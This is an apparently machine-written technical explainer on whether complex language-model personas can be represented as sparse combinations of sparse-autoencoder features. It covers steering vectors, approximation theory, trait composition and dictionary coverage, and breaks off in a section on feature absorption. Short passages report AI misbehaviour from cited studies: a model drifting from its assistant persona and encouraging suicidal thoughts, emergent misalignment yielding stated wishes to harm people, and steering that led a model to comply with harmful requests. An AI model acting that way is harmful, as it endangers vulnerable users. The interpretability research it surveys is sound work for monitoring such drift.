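# Can complex personas be expressed as sparse combinations of dictionary features?

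## Personas, dictionary features and sparse combinations

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write in the voice of many characters. If a user tells it to answer as a gruff sea captain who teaches arithmetic to children, it will grumble about barnacles, withhold the answer to 7 × 8 until the child has tried, and describe itself as a man with forty years at sea. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model while it produces text like this. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks those numbers down into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. It is an open question whether a few such components can represent the whole persona, or only individual traits such as the captain's gruffness.

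A trait is a single behavioral tendency, such as the captain's gruffness, which many other characters share. A role is an occupation or archetype that a noun can name, such as "sea captain" or "teacher". The captain is a persona, a character the model speaks as, with several traits, a voice and a self-description that hold across topics. If the child stops doing sums and asks about dinosaurs, he is still gruff, still a sailor and still unwilling to hand out answers.

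Researchers often measure traits and roles separately. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models across 275 roles, such as pirate, then repeated the procedure for 240 traits. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared persona labels with both roles and traits. Replies labeled Technician lay toward the mathematician and statistician roles, while replies labeled Healer were low on the traits impolite and apathetic.

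A persona also includes things that a list of traits doesn't cover, such as knowledge and relations. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, graded characters on all three. A GPT model scored 96.4 out of 100 on traits when given the character description, and still scored 79.3 against the same description when it wasn't given it. Much of what a description specifies is ordinary good behavior that a model shows anyway, so a high trait score can overstate how much of the persona the model has taken on.

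*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses "persona" more strictly, to mean a stable profile of dispositions that an observer can identify again on another occasion. A character that a model plays on request may not qualify. The paper's clearest example is the helpful assistant that answers by default. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also treats this assistant as a character, one that later training selects and refines from the many that a model learns to simulate from its training text. Years of training effort go into the default assistant, so a captain improvised from one line of instructions may have a quite different internal basis, and results about one may not apply to the other.

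### Activations as sums of directions

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it carries a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector's values at a given token and layer are the model's activations.

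Much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. A standard illustration, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, is that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen": the difference isolates gender. The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis, and *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a version of it as a sum:

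h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here h is the activation vector, b is a constant, each v is a unit vector that stands for a concept, and each a is the amount of that concept present. If gruffness has a direction v that is nearly perpendicular to the others, the dot product of (h − b) with v measures how much gruffness the activation contains, and adding a multiple of v changes the amount. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one, and that they differ in which representations count as the same.

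A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they could store more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. In this arrangement, called superposition, the features' directions overlap, which works because the overlapping features are seldom active together.

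Three concepts in a plane show the mechanism. Let gruffness be g = (1, 0), seafaring s = (−0.5, 0.87) and teaching t = (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose only gruffness is present, at strength 2, which gives h = (2, 0). The dot products of h with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this geometry to show that recovery is exact when one feature is active, but that when all three are equally strong, their vectors sum to zero, which makes that state indistinguishable from one with no active features.

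The captain is harder to represent because he needs all three at once. Directions can overlap far less in several thousand dimensions than in a plane, so a few concepts active at the same time need not cancel each other out. But superposition relies on concepts being active rarely and mostly at different times, and a persona keeps a group of them active together for a whole conversation.

### Sparse autoencoders

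A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations to recover such directions without knowing them in advance. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors (this b belongs to the encoder), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z is much longer than h, but almost all of its entries are zero. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

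loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part penalizes bad reconstruction. The second part, a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, pushes those entries toward zero. Some designs drop the second part and keep only the K largest entries (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a direction in the residual stream. A feature is one such entry together with its activation strength; many papers call it a latent. Dictionary size is the number of features an SAE has, and L0 is the average number of features active per token.

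The plane example shows what can go wrong even with a perfect dictionary. Give the decoder the columns g, s and t, let the encoder take dot products with the same three directions, and set b and c to zero. Now take a sailor who is gruff at strength 2 and nautical at strength 1, and who teaches nobody:

| Quantity | Gruffness | Seafaring | Teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True strength | 2 | 1 | 0 |
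| Dot product with h | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Code after ReLU | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The activation is h = 2g + s = (1.5, 0.87) and the reconstruction is 1.5g = (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.75 against a squared length of 3, so gruffness alone accounts for 75 percent of the squared length, even though the reconstruction omits the sea feature entirely. A search over small nonnegative combinations would find the exact answer, 2g + s. But with the penalty included, the exact code has a loss of 3λ and the code with gruffness alone has a loss of 0.75 + 1.5λ, so the incomplete code has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.5.

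Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied role play in Google's Gemma 3 4B model with dictionaries of about 65,000 features per layer. At the upper end, Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. These figures do not measure how many concepts the model has, because whoever trains the SAE chooses its size. A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and a general feature may stay inactive where a more specific one has taken over its role (feature absorption).

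Features come without names, so researchers label them afterwards by reading the texts on which a feature is most active, or by strengthening it and observing what the model writes. Danilov and colleagues used the second method and found groups of features that sound like components of a captain persona. Their Tone features made the text more formal, childlike or gritty, and their Concept features introduced subjects such as animals, heavy machinery or teaching. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which treats SAE features as a set of detectors without known labels, points out that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to be complete. For example, it may have a feature for gruff speech but none for gruffness that softens when a child gets the sum right.

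### From a character to a vector, and back

To ask whether a few features make up the captain, one first needs a vector for the captain. The usual choice is a difference-in-means direction. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, define it as the average activation over the tokens of one set of responses minus the average over another:

v = mean(activations with the persona) − mean(activations without it)

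To compute an average for each role, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) per role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used a second language model to judge whether each response expressed the role, then averaged the residual stream over the responses that did. Because every role answered the same questions, subtracting one role's average from another's removes much of the questions' effect and leaves the effect of the character.

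Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the persona. Hiramatsu and colleagues scale α to the typical length of the activations at the chosen layer, so the push is a fixed fraction of that length.

A difference-in-means vector is a dense direction, and researchers use it without requiring it to be a combination of a few features. It contains everything that separates the two sets of responses on average. For the captain, that would include gruffness and ships, and perhaps also short sentences, old-fashioned grammar and a lower reading level. Such mixtures have side effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that steering with a "happiness" vector could lead a model to comply with harmful requests.

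An SAE offers a replacement for v. In the simplest case it is the decoder direction dⱼ of a single feature, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, so that h′ = h + αdⱼ. Danilov and colleagues also multiply by the highest activation they observed for the feature, which keeps the push in proportion to its natural range. For a persona the natural candidate is a weighted sum over a small set of features:

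v ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here k might be 5 or 50, out of tens of thousands of features. Several methods build sums of this kind. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes Feature Guided Activation Additions, which constructs the steering vector by optimizing over SAE features. *DeSRPA* (2026), a system for spoken role play, learns a sparse vector u and adds it to the code z. Since the decoder is linear, D(z + u) + c equals ĥ + Du, so editing the code adds a weighted sum of decoder directions to the reconstruction. The system trains separate vectors for personality, response to context and manner of speech, and applies the manner-of-speech vector at a later layer than the other two. Its designers therefore do not expect one short list of features at one layer to represent a whole character.

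The question only has content if the combination must be sparse. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions will normally span that space. Every vector, including random noise, is then an exact combination of features if the sum may use thousands of them with positive and negative weights. The captain is a combination in that sense too, so the answer depends on how small k can be and what "make up" means.

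### Three tests

The reconstruction test measures how closely a weighted sum of a few features, Σwⱼdⱼ, approximates the persona's activation vector v. A common score is the share of v's squared length that the sum captures, 1 − ‖v − Σwⱼdⱼ‖²/‖v‖². Lu and colleagues found that the main axes of variation among their roles accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations on ordinary assistant responses; the rest probably reflects content and syntax. An SAE can therefore reconstruct raw activations well but reconstruct the persona poorly, so a test of the persona has to measure how well the features reconstruct v itself.

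The steering test checks whether adding the few features makes the model act as the persona. For the captain, a judge would look for gruffness, sailor's talk, patience with wrong answers and a consistent account of himself, both on arithmetic and on unrelated subjects. The unsteered model needs a score on the same scale, because *ANIMASK* found that a model with no character description could do well.

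The composition test is whether the joint effect of two directions can be predicted from their separate effects. Let E(v) be the change in some measured behavior when the vector v is added. Two directions compose if E(v₁ + v₂) is close to E(v₁) + E(v₂), or if some other fixed rule gives the joint effect from the separate ones. The effects may not add even though the vectors do, because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear and each generated word becomes input for the next.

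These tests can give different results. In the plane example, gruffness alone captured 75 percent of the sailor's vector, which is a good reconstruction score, but steering with it would produce a gruff character who isn't a sailor. In trained models too, a component's size is a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction. When they replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, the model's output barely changed.

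The opposite failure is just as possible. Suppose steering with a single seafaring feature, a small part of v, makes the model open with a sentence a sailor might say. The model then continues from that sentence, and if it has learned from fiction what old captains are like, it may add the gruffness, the forty years at sea and the tall stories without further steering. The single feature would pass the steering test by cueing a character stored elsewhere in the model, but it would fail the reconstruction test badly.

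Composition can fail even when both of the other tests succeed. Suppose a gruffness feature alone raises a judge's gruffness rating from 1 to 7 out of 10, and a teaching feature alone leaves it at 1. Adding the two effects gives a predicted rating of 7 for a gruff teacher. If the steered model scores 3, because talk of teaching brings patience with it, someone can still retune the weights by hand until the captain appears. But the next character will need its own search, and testing features separately won't predict how a new mixture behaves. Lu and colleagues' data give some reason to expect this problem with the captain. In Qwen 3 32B, pirate was among the five roles least similar to the default assistant, while in Llama 3.3 70B, teacher was among the five most similar. If both facts hold within one model, the pirate and teacher parts of the captain lie in opposite directions along what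 the same study found to be the main axis of variation among roles.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and the three tests support claims at different levels. A good geometric fit to v falls short of the fourth level, which requires that the reconstruction can replace the original activation without changing the model's behavior. Steering provides evidence for the fifth, which concerns causal effect, but it must also show that the effect runs through the claimed pathway. Composition comes closest to the sixth, which requires correct predictions for cases not used to build the account. Published work often reports one of these results but describes it as if it were another.

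### Why the answer matters

Monitoring is the most immediate use. Lu and colleagues followed a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, in which the model drifted away from its assistant character and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. They measured the drift as one number along a dense axis. If a few labeled features made up the character, a monitor could also show what was changing, such as caution fading while theatrical speech grew. The features would need to follow the character reliably, which is close to the reconstruction test, but they would not need to work for steering.

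Editing is more demanding, because a school might want the captain to be less gruff but keep his arithmetic and sea stories. Subtracting a dense gruffness vector risks removing whatever else the averaging mixed in. With a sparse description, an editor could turn down one entry, provided that the entry has a causal effect that does not depend heavily on the others. Selective editing therefore depends on the composition test, which a demonstration of a single successful persona does not address.

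Developers also want to know how training has changed a model's character. Marks and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, produces broadly harmful behavior, including stated wishes to hurt people. A developer who finds such behavior would like a list of the traits that changed, but usually cannot say beforehand which ones to check. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful here. Simpler methods do not uncover concepts that nobody thought to name, although large evaluations had found these methods better than SAEs at detecting or steering toward a concept named in advance.

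Marks and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such audits because they expect training to reuse representations of character that the model already had. They caution that representations later training builds from scratch may be harder to interpret, so current methods may mostly find the reused ones. In that case, a short, readable list of features could account for most of a persona but omit what later training added.

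## What theory predicts

The reconstruction test has a precise form in approximation theory. Choose weights c for the decoder directions that bring Dc as close as possible to the persona vector v:

σₖ(v) = min ‖v − Dc‖, where c has at most k nonzero entries

Gribonval and Nielsen (2011), in *The restricted isometry property meets nonlinear approximation with redundant frames*, call σₖ the error of best k-term approximation. Finding the true minimum error is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search through a large dictionary. Researchers instead use greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, or an SAE's encoder. Either method can miss a better combination, so a large error doesn't prove that no accurate sparse combination exists.

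### How small k has to be

Enough features can reproduce any vector, so k, the number of features in the combination, has to be far below the width of the residual stream, which is 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Even with a small k, part of the score is due to chance.

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, worked out how lucky a single match can be. Take any p directions in n dimensions, and a random direction chosen independently of them. For large p and n, the best absolute cosine between the random direction and any of the p is very unlikely to exceed

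√(1 − p^(−2/(n−1)))

With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine expected between a random vector and any feature is about 0.098. A feature with a cosine of 0.1 to the captain's vector captures only 1 percent of that vector's squared length, about what the best-matching feature would capture by chance. By a similar count over all sets of twenty features, even the best twenty would capture less than a fifth of a random vector's squared length.

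Real activations are easier to fit than random vectors because they vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 74,000 features, of which 160 were active per token. An ordinary SAE explained 85 percent of the variance, and an SAE with decoder directions fixed at random values still explained 58 percent. A persona's reconstruction score should therefore be compared with the score from random directions at the same k.

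### Sparse tokens, dense averages

Even if an SAE needs only a hundred or so features for each token, a persona may need more, because v is an average over thousands of tokens and different tokens activate different features. *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations* (2011) points out that the sum of two N-term approximations is an N-term approximation only if both use the same terms.

Suppose the captain persona raises the average activation of 20 features by 0.8 each and of 2,000 others by 0.05 each. Assume that all these features are perpendicular unit vectors and that none is active without the persona. The 20 might cover gruff tone and nautical speech, each active at strength 2 on 40 percent of the captain's tokens. The 2,000 might cover subjects such as barnacles, rope or bad weather, each active at strength 5 on 1 percent of tokens. On average, a token then has 8 active features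 from the first group and 20 from the second, so its code is sparse even though the average over all tokens involves all 2,020 features.

The first group contributes 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 to the squared length of v and the second contributes 2,000 × 0.05² = 5, for a total of 17.8. Keeping the largest shifts first gives:

| Features kept | Share of squared length | Cosine with v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 0.19 |
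| 20 | 72% | 0.85 |
| 1,020 | 86% | 0.93 |
| 1,664 | 95% | 0.97 |
| 2,020 | 100% | 1.00 |

Whether 20 features "make up" this captain depends on what the long tail is. It could be most of what makes him a sea captain rather than just a gruff man. It could also be noise, because with 100 independent samples, the average activation of a rare feature has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the shift itself. A real persona also makes some features less active, so its vector needs negative weights, which an SAE's encoder cannot output.

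The whole curve of σₖ against k is more informative than its value at one k. Gribonval and Nielsen proved that in most large random dictionaries, the error falls at a given rate if and only if the vector has a representation whose weights, sorted by size, shrink correspondingly fast. The captain's curve drops quickly for 20 features and then flattens, which a single value wouldn't show. Trained dictionaries needn't behave like random ones, so the theorem is only a guide here.

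### Few dimensions or few features

A set of personas is low-dimensional if all their vectors lie close to one small subspace. It is sparse if each vector needs only a few features, which can differ from persona to persona. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) draws the same distinction between linear approximation, which fixes the terms in advance, and best M-term approximation, which chooses them separately for each target.

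Low dimensionality and sparsity do not imply each other. If all personas lay along one axis with equal weight on 2,000 perpendicular features, the set would be one-dimensional, but the best single feature would have a cosine of only 0.02 with the axis, and capturing 95 percent of the axis's squared length would take 1,900 features. If instead 100 roles each used five features of their own, every role would be extremely sparse, but the set would be high-dimensional and use 500 features in total. Finding that a few principal axes describe many roles is therefore evidence for control with a few dense directions, but researchers still have to decompose those axes to learn whether a few SAE features would be enough.

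### Several lists for one vector

Even an exact short list may not be the only one. Let gruffness be g = (1, 0) and seafaring s = (0, 1), and let the dictionary also contain a feature r = (0.71, 0.71) that is active for old sea dogs, who are both. The vector (2, 1) then has three exact two-feature descriptions:

- 2g + s, a very gruff man who is somewhat nautical
- g + 1.41r, an old sea dog with extra gruffness
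- 2.83r − s, an old sea dog who is less nautical than most

The two are identical as steering vectors, but editing them gives different results. Deleting the gruffness entry from the first leaves (0, 1), a sailor with no gruffness, while deleting it from the second leaves (1, 1), a sailor who is still gruff.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for sparse descriptions to be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, and if it exceeds 2m, no vector has two different exact descriptions with m features or fewer. Here the spark is 3, so the condition fails even for m = 2. Computing the spark is NP-hard, but a simpler test uses μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two features. Descriptions are unique when m is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. For 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions,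 μ is about 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness only up to four features. This worst-case bound is pessimistic for random dictionaries. In trained dictionaries, feature splitting can produce pairs of features with much higher cosines, which lowers the bound. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries meet such conditions.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also recover the correct features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. When all 3,200 true features were equally frequent, three SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3). A fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the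 variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. A dictionary can thus reconstruct a persona's vector reasonably well from features that do not match the ones that generated it.

### Why effects may not add

The composition test concerns behavior, for which the geometry of v is only part of the story. Let f(h) be a behavioral score, such as a judge's gruffness rating, when the activation is h. For two added vectors a and b, the interaction term is

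I = f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h)

The interaction I equals the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, so it is zero when the effects add. The nonlinear layers after the intervention can make it positive or negative. For example, if a unit in a later layer stays at zero until its input passes 1.5, and vectors a and b each supply 1, then neither has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 0.5, so I = 0.5. If the unit instead responds from zero and saturates at 1, each vector alone produces an output of 1 and so does the pair, so I = −1.

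For small vectors a and b, the interaction is approximately aᵀHb, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. This interaction can be large even when a and b are perpendicular, because H depends on how the later layers combine them.

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) reports trait ratings from which the term can be computed. The simplest case is a = b, where the same vector is added twice. For "nervous", the ratings were 13.0 without steering, 45.6 with the vector added once and 96.8 with it added twice, so I = +18.6. For "careless", they were 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2, so I = −68.6. The 100-point ceiling explains part of the negative value, but both signs stay the same when the ratings are converted to log-odds, which have no ceiling.

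Some pairs do add, such as "outgoing" and "compassionate". Combining two of Feng and colleagues' experiments on these traits gives an interaction of 0.1 points on the compassion rating (96.2 − 91.0 − 95.9 + 90.8), well within the measurement error. But the unsteered model already scored 90.8, which left little room for an interaction to appear. Across a wider range of traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classed 40 of 171 pairs of added vectors as destructive.

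### Theorems about combining traits

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) states conditions under which trait vectors should combine. It uses dense difference-in-means vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Here vᵢ is the vector for trait i, μᵢ is vᵢ scaled to length 1, and α is the cosine between μᵢ and μⱼ.

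Their main assumption is that a trait's score g responds almost linearly to a small shift δ within the subspace of trait directions:

gᵢ(h + δ) = gᵢ(h) + aᵢ(δ · μᵢ) + error, with |error| ≤ Lᵢ‖δ‖²

This already limits the interaction term, which can be at most 2L(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) for perpendicular a and b. The theory therefore largely assumes additivity near the starting point, and doubling both vectors quadruples the permitted deviation. Ma and colleagues also assume that adapting the model to a persona shifts its activations mainly along μᵢ, with a leftover of at most a small fraction β of their length, and that adding vᵢ alone brings trait i close to its maximum score.

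The composition theorem concerns the activation h + vᵢ + λvⱼ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors for two traits and α is the cosine between them. If α is zero or positive, both traits come close to their maximum once λ ≥ 1 − α + Cβ, where C is a constant, provided that λβ stays small. If α is negative, no value of λ brings both traits close to their maximum. The linear part is enough to show why. If the vectors have equal length and a full push is 1, trait i receives a push of 1 + λα and trait j receives α + λ. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between a concise and an expert tone. At that value, trait j needs λ = 1.45 to receive a full push, which leaves trait i with a push of 0.35.

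That impossibility holds only if the first weight is fixed at 1. If both weights can vary, setting each to 1/(1 + α), here 1.82, gives both traits their full effect under the linear assumption. However, the resulting vector is longer and may leave the region where linearity holds.

The negation theorem covers removing trait j while keeping trait i. If the traits are perpendicular, a sufficiently negative λ does this. If they are opposed, a range of negative values works, and in the linear picture subtracting vⱼ also strengthens trait i. For mildly similar traits, the theorem shows only that a small positive λ keeps trait i strong and leaves trait j below full strength. A school could therefore remove the captain's gruffness most easily if it were perpendicular or opposed to his other traits.

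A third theorem comes closest to describing a persona built from parts. It assumes five perpendicular directions, one for each Big Five trait, and a new persona whose direction lies almost entirely in their span. Some weighted sum of the five vectors then produces the persona, with an error that grows with the square of the part outside the span. The captain probably doesn't meet this condition, because the Big Five traits don't cover barnacles or multiplication tables.

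The paper does not include proofs of these theorems. Its experiments test whether trait measurements stay stable when the prompts are reworded, but they do not test composition. Ma and colleagues also concede that real trait directions can be correlated and that trait effects can depend strongly on context.

The theorems don't cover feature dictionaries, but the linear assumption still implies a prediction for sparse steering. The 20-feature version of the captain's vector has 72 percent of the full vector's push along v. Multiplying it by 1.39 restores the whole push, so the rescaled version should steer as well as the dense vector. It also has a component perpendicular to v, with 63 percent of v's length. Much of this component may lie outside the trait subspace, where the theory makes no assumptions about its effect. It could be harmless, or it could push the captain's speech toward a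 caricature built from his 20 strongest features.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider how steering changes a model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token. Adding a steering vector v to an activation with small strength t changes the logits by approximately tJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then to this approximation v plus any multiple of u changes the logits exactly as v does. Infinitely many vectors then fit the model's behavior equally well, so behavior alone cannot identify v.

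The argument requires the functions to be differentiable almost everywhere, prompts varied enough to distinguish the trait, and a nonzero J. It also requires a nonzero u with Ju = 0. Such a u may not exist, because a model has far more possible tokens than residual dimensions, so every direction could affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that some directions effectively have no effect, and estimate effective ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 for Qwen 2.5 3B. But they computed these ranks from the spread of activations over 200 prompts, and the directions in which activations vary may differ from those that affect the output. If each prompt supplied one activation, the estimate also could never exceed 200. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on prompts about arithmetic may have one on prompts about dinosaurs.

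The main experiment steered both models toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added a random perpendicular unit vector to the steering vector. This barely changed the classifiers' trait scores, with an average effect size of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector v, it moved Qwen's logits by 85 to 105 percent as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54 to 84 percent. So the added vectors were not in the null space of J. The experiment supports the weaker claim that quite different changes to the output can receive the same trait score.

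A steering vector only has to match the effect of v, so a few features might steer the model successfully even if they reconstruct v badly. For the same reason, success is weaker evidence that the model uses those features to represent the captain. If J had rank 60, almost any 60 features, given the right weights, would exactly reproduce the first-order effect of v on a single prompt. Requiring sparsity might narrow the choice to one set of features, but Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test that. A more demanding test would fit the weights on arithmetic lessons and then check whether the model still plays the captain in a conversation about dinosaurs, where J is different and there is no reason to expect an accidental match to hold.

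## What feature dictionaries cover, miss and split

The theory above took the dictionary as given. In practice, researchers choose its size, training data and random starting point, and each choice changes which features it contains. A few features can represent the captain only if the dictionary covers his traits.

### Looking for known concepts

A coverage audit takes a list of concepts that a model demonstrably knows and checks which ones have a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran an early audit on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any of the explanations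 was specific to that concept.

Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Frequency explained many such gaps. A chemical element, city, animal or food was more likely than not to have a feature if it appeared more often than about once per N tokens of training text, where N is the number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

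| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | Approximate frequency needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

This rule makes a single feature for the captain unlikely. Suppose gruff speech takes up 1 in 1,000 tokens, seafaring 1 in 10,000 and arithmetic lessons 1 in 10,000, all independently. A gruff sailor then appears once in 10 million tokens, just often enough for a feature in the largest dictionary. A gruff sailor who teaches arithmetic appears once in 100 billion tokens, so a dictionary would need about 100 billion live features to have one for him. The rule comes from concepts that a single word can name, so extending it to characters is a guess.

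A combination of other features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A sparse description of the captain would combine features in the same way.

Some features in the dictionaries have labels that sound like traits. Willison, in a post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes one for sycophantic praise from the smallest dictionary and one for sarcastic praise from the largest. But these labels can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that they describe only a feature's strongest examples, and that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. Their audit looked for concepts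 that a text mentions, but expressing a persona requires features that are active when the model itself is being sarcastic or gruff.

### From splitting to composition

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer and observed feature splitting. One feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. In dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature at 1 million features became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

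Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, worked out how to separate finer versions of old features from new information. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Their method, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each feature of the larger SAE, find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
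2. If the cosine is below 0.7, add the feature to the smaller SAE. This usually improves reconstruction, so the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked.
3. If the cosine is above 0.7, adding the feature usually makes reconstruction worse, because the SAE now represents the same thing twice. Instead, remove the similar features from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

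Small dictionaries miss some features altogether. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the SAE that had the feature.

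Stitching also revealed features in larger SAEs that each resembled several smaller-SAE features, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, and so represent a blue square with a single feature. The sparsity penalty favors using fewer active features, even though the "blue square" feature adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

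To see how common such compounds are, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each feature. It decomposed the Einstein feature into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decomposition left out a good part of each feature. Its entries also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

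The "old sea dog" feature from the earlier example would be a compound of this kind, so dictionary size can determine which description of the captain an SAE produces. A larger dictionary may give a shorter list of features, but a smaller one with a separate gruffness feature is easier to edit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

Even a larger dictionary may not separate some combinations. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart. If every sailor in the training text were gruff, the dictionary's seafaring feature could end up including sailors' gruffness.

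### When a general feature goes quiet

Splitting is harmless if the narrow features together cover everything the broad one did and their labels make this clear. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less visible problem called feature absorption, in which the broad feature remains and looks intact but fails to activate on some inputs where it should.

Take a "sarcastic" feature and a narrower one for sarcastic film reviews. Let s be the direction for sarcasm and f the direction for whatever is peculiar to sarcastic film reviews, with s and f perpendicular and of length 1. In such a review the activation is s + f, and the SAE can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

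| Code | Active features | Sum of strengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sarcastic" (s) at 1 and "film review" (f) at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged feature (0.71s + 0.71f) at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

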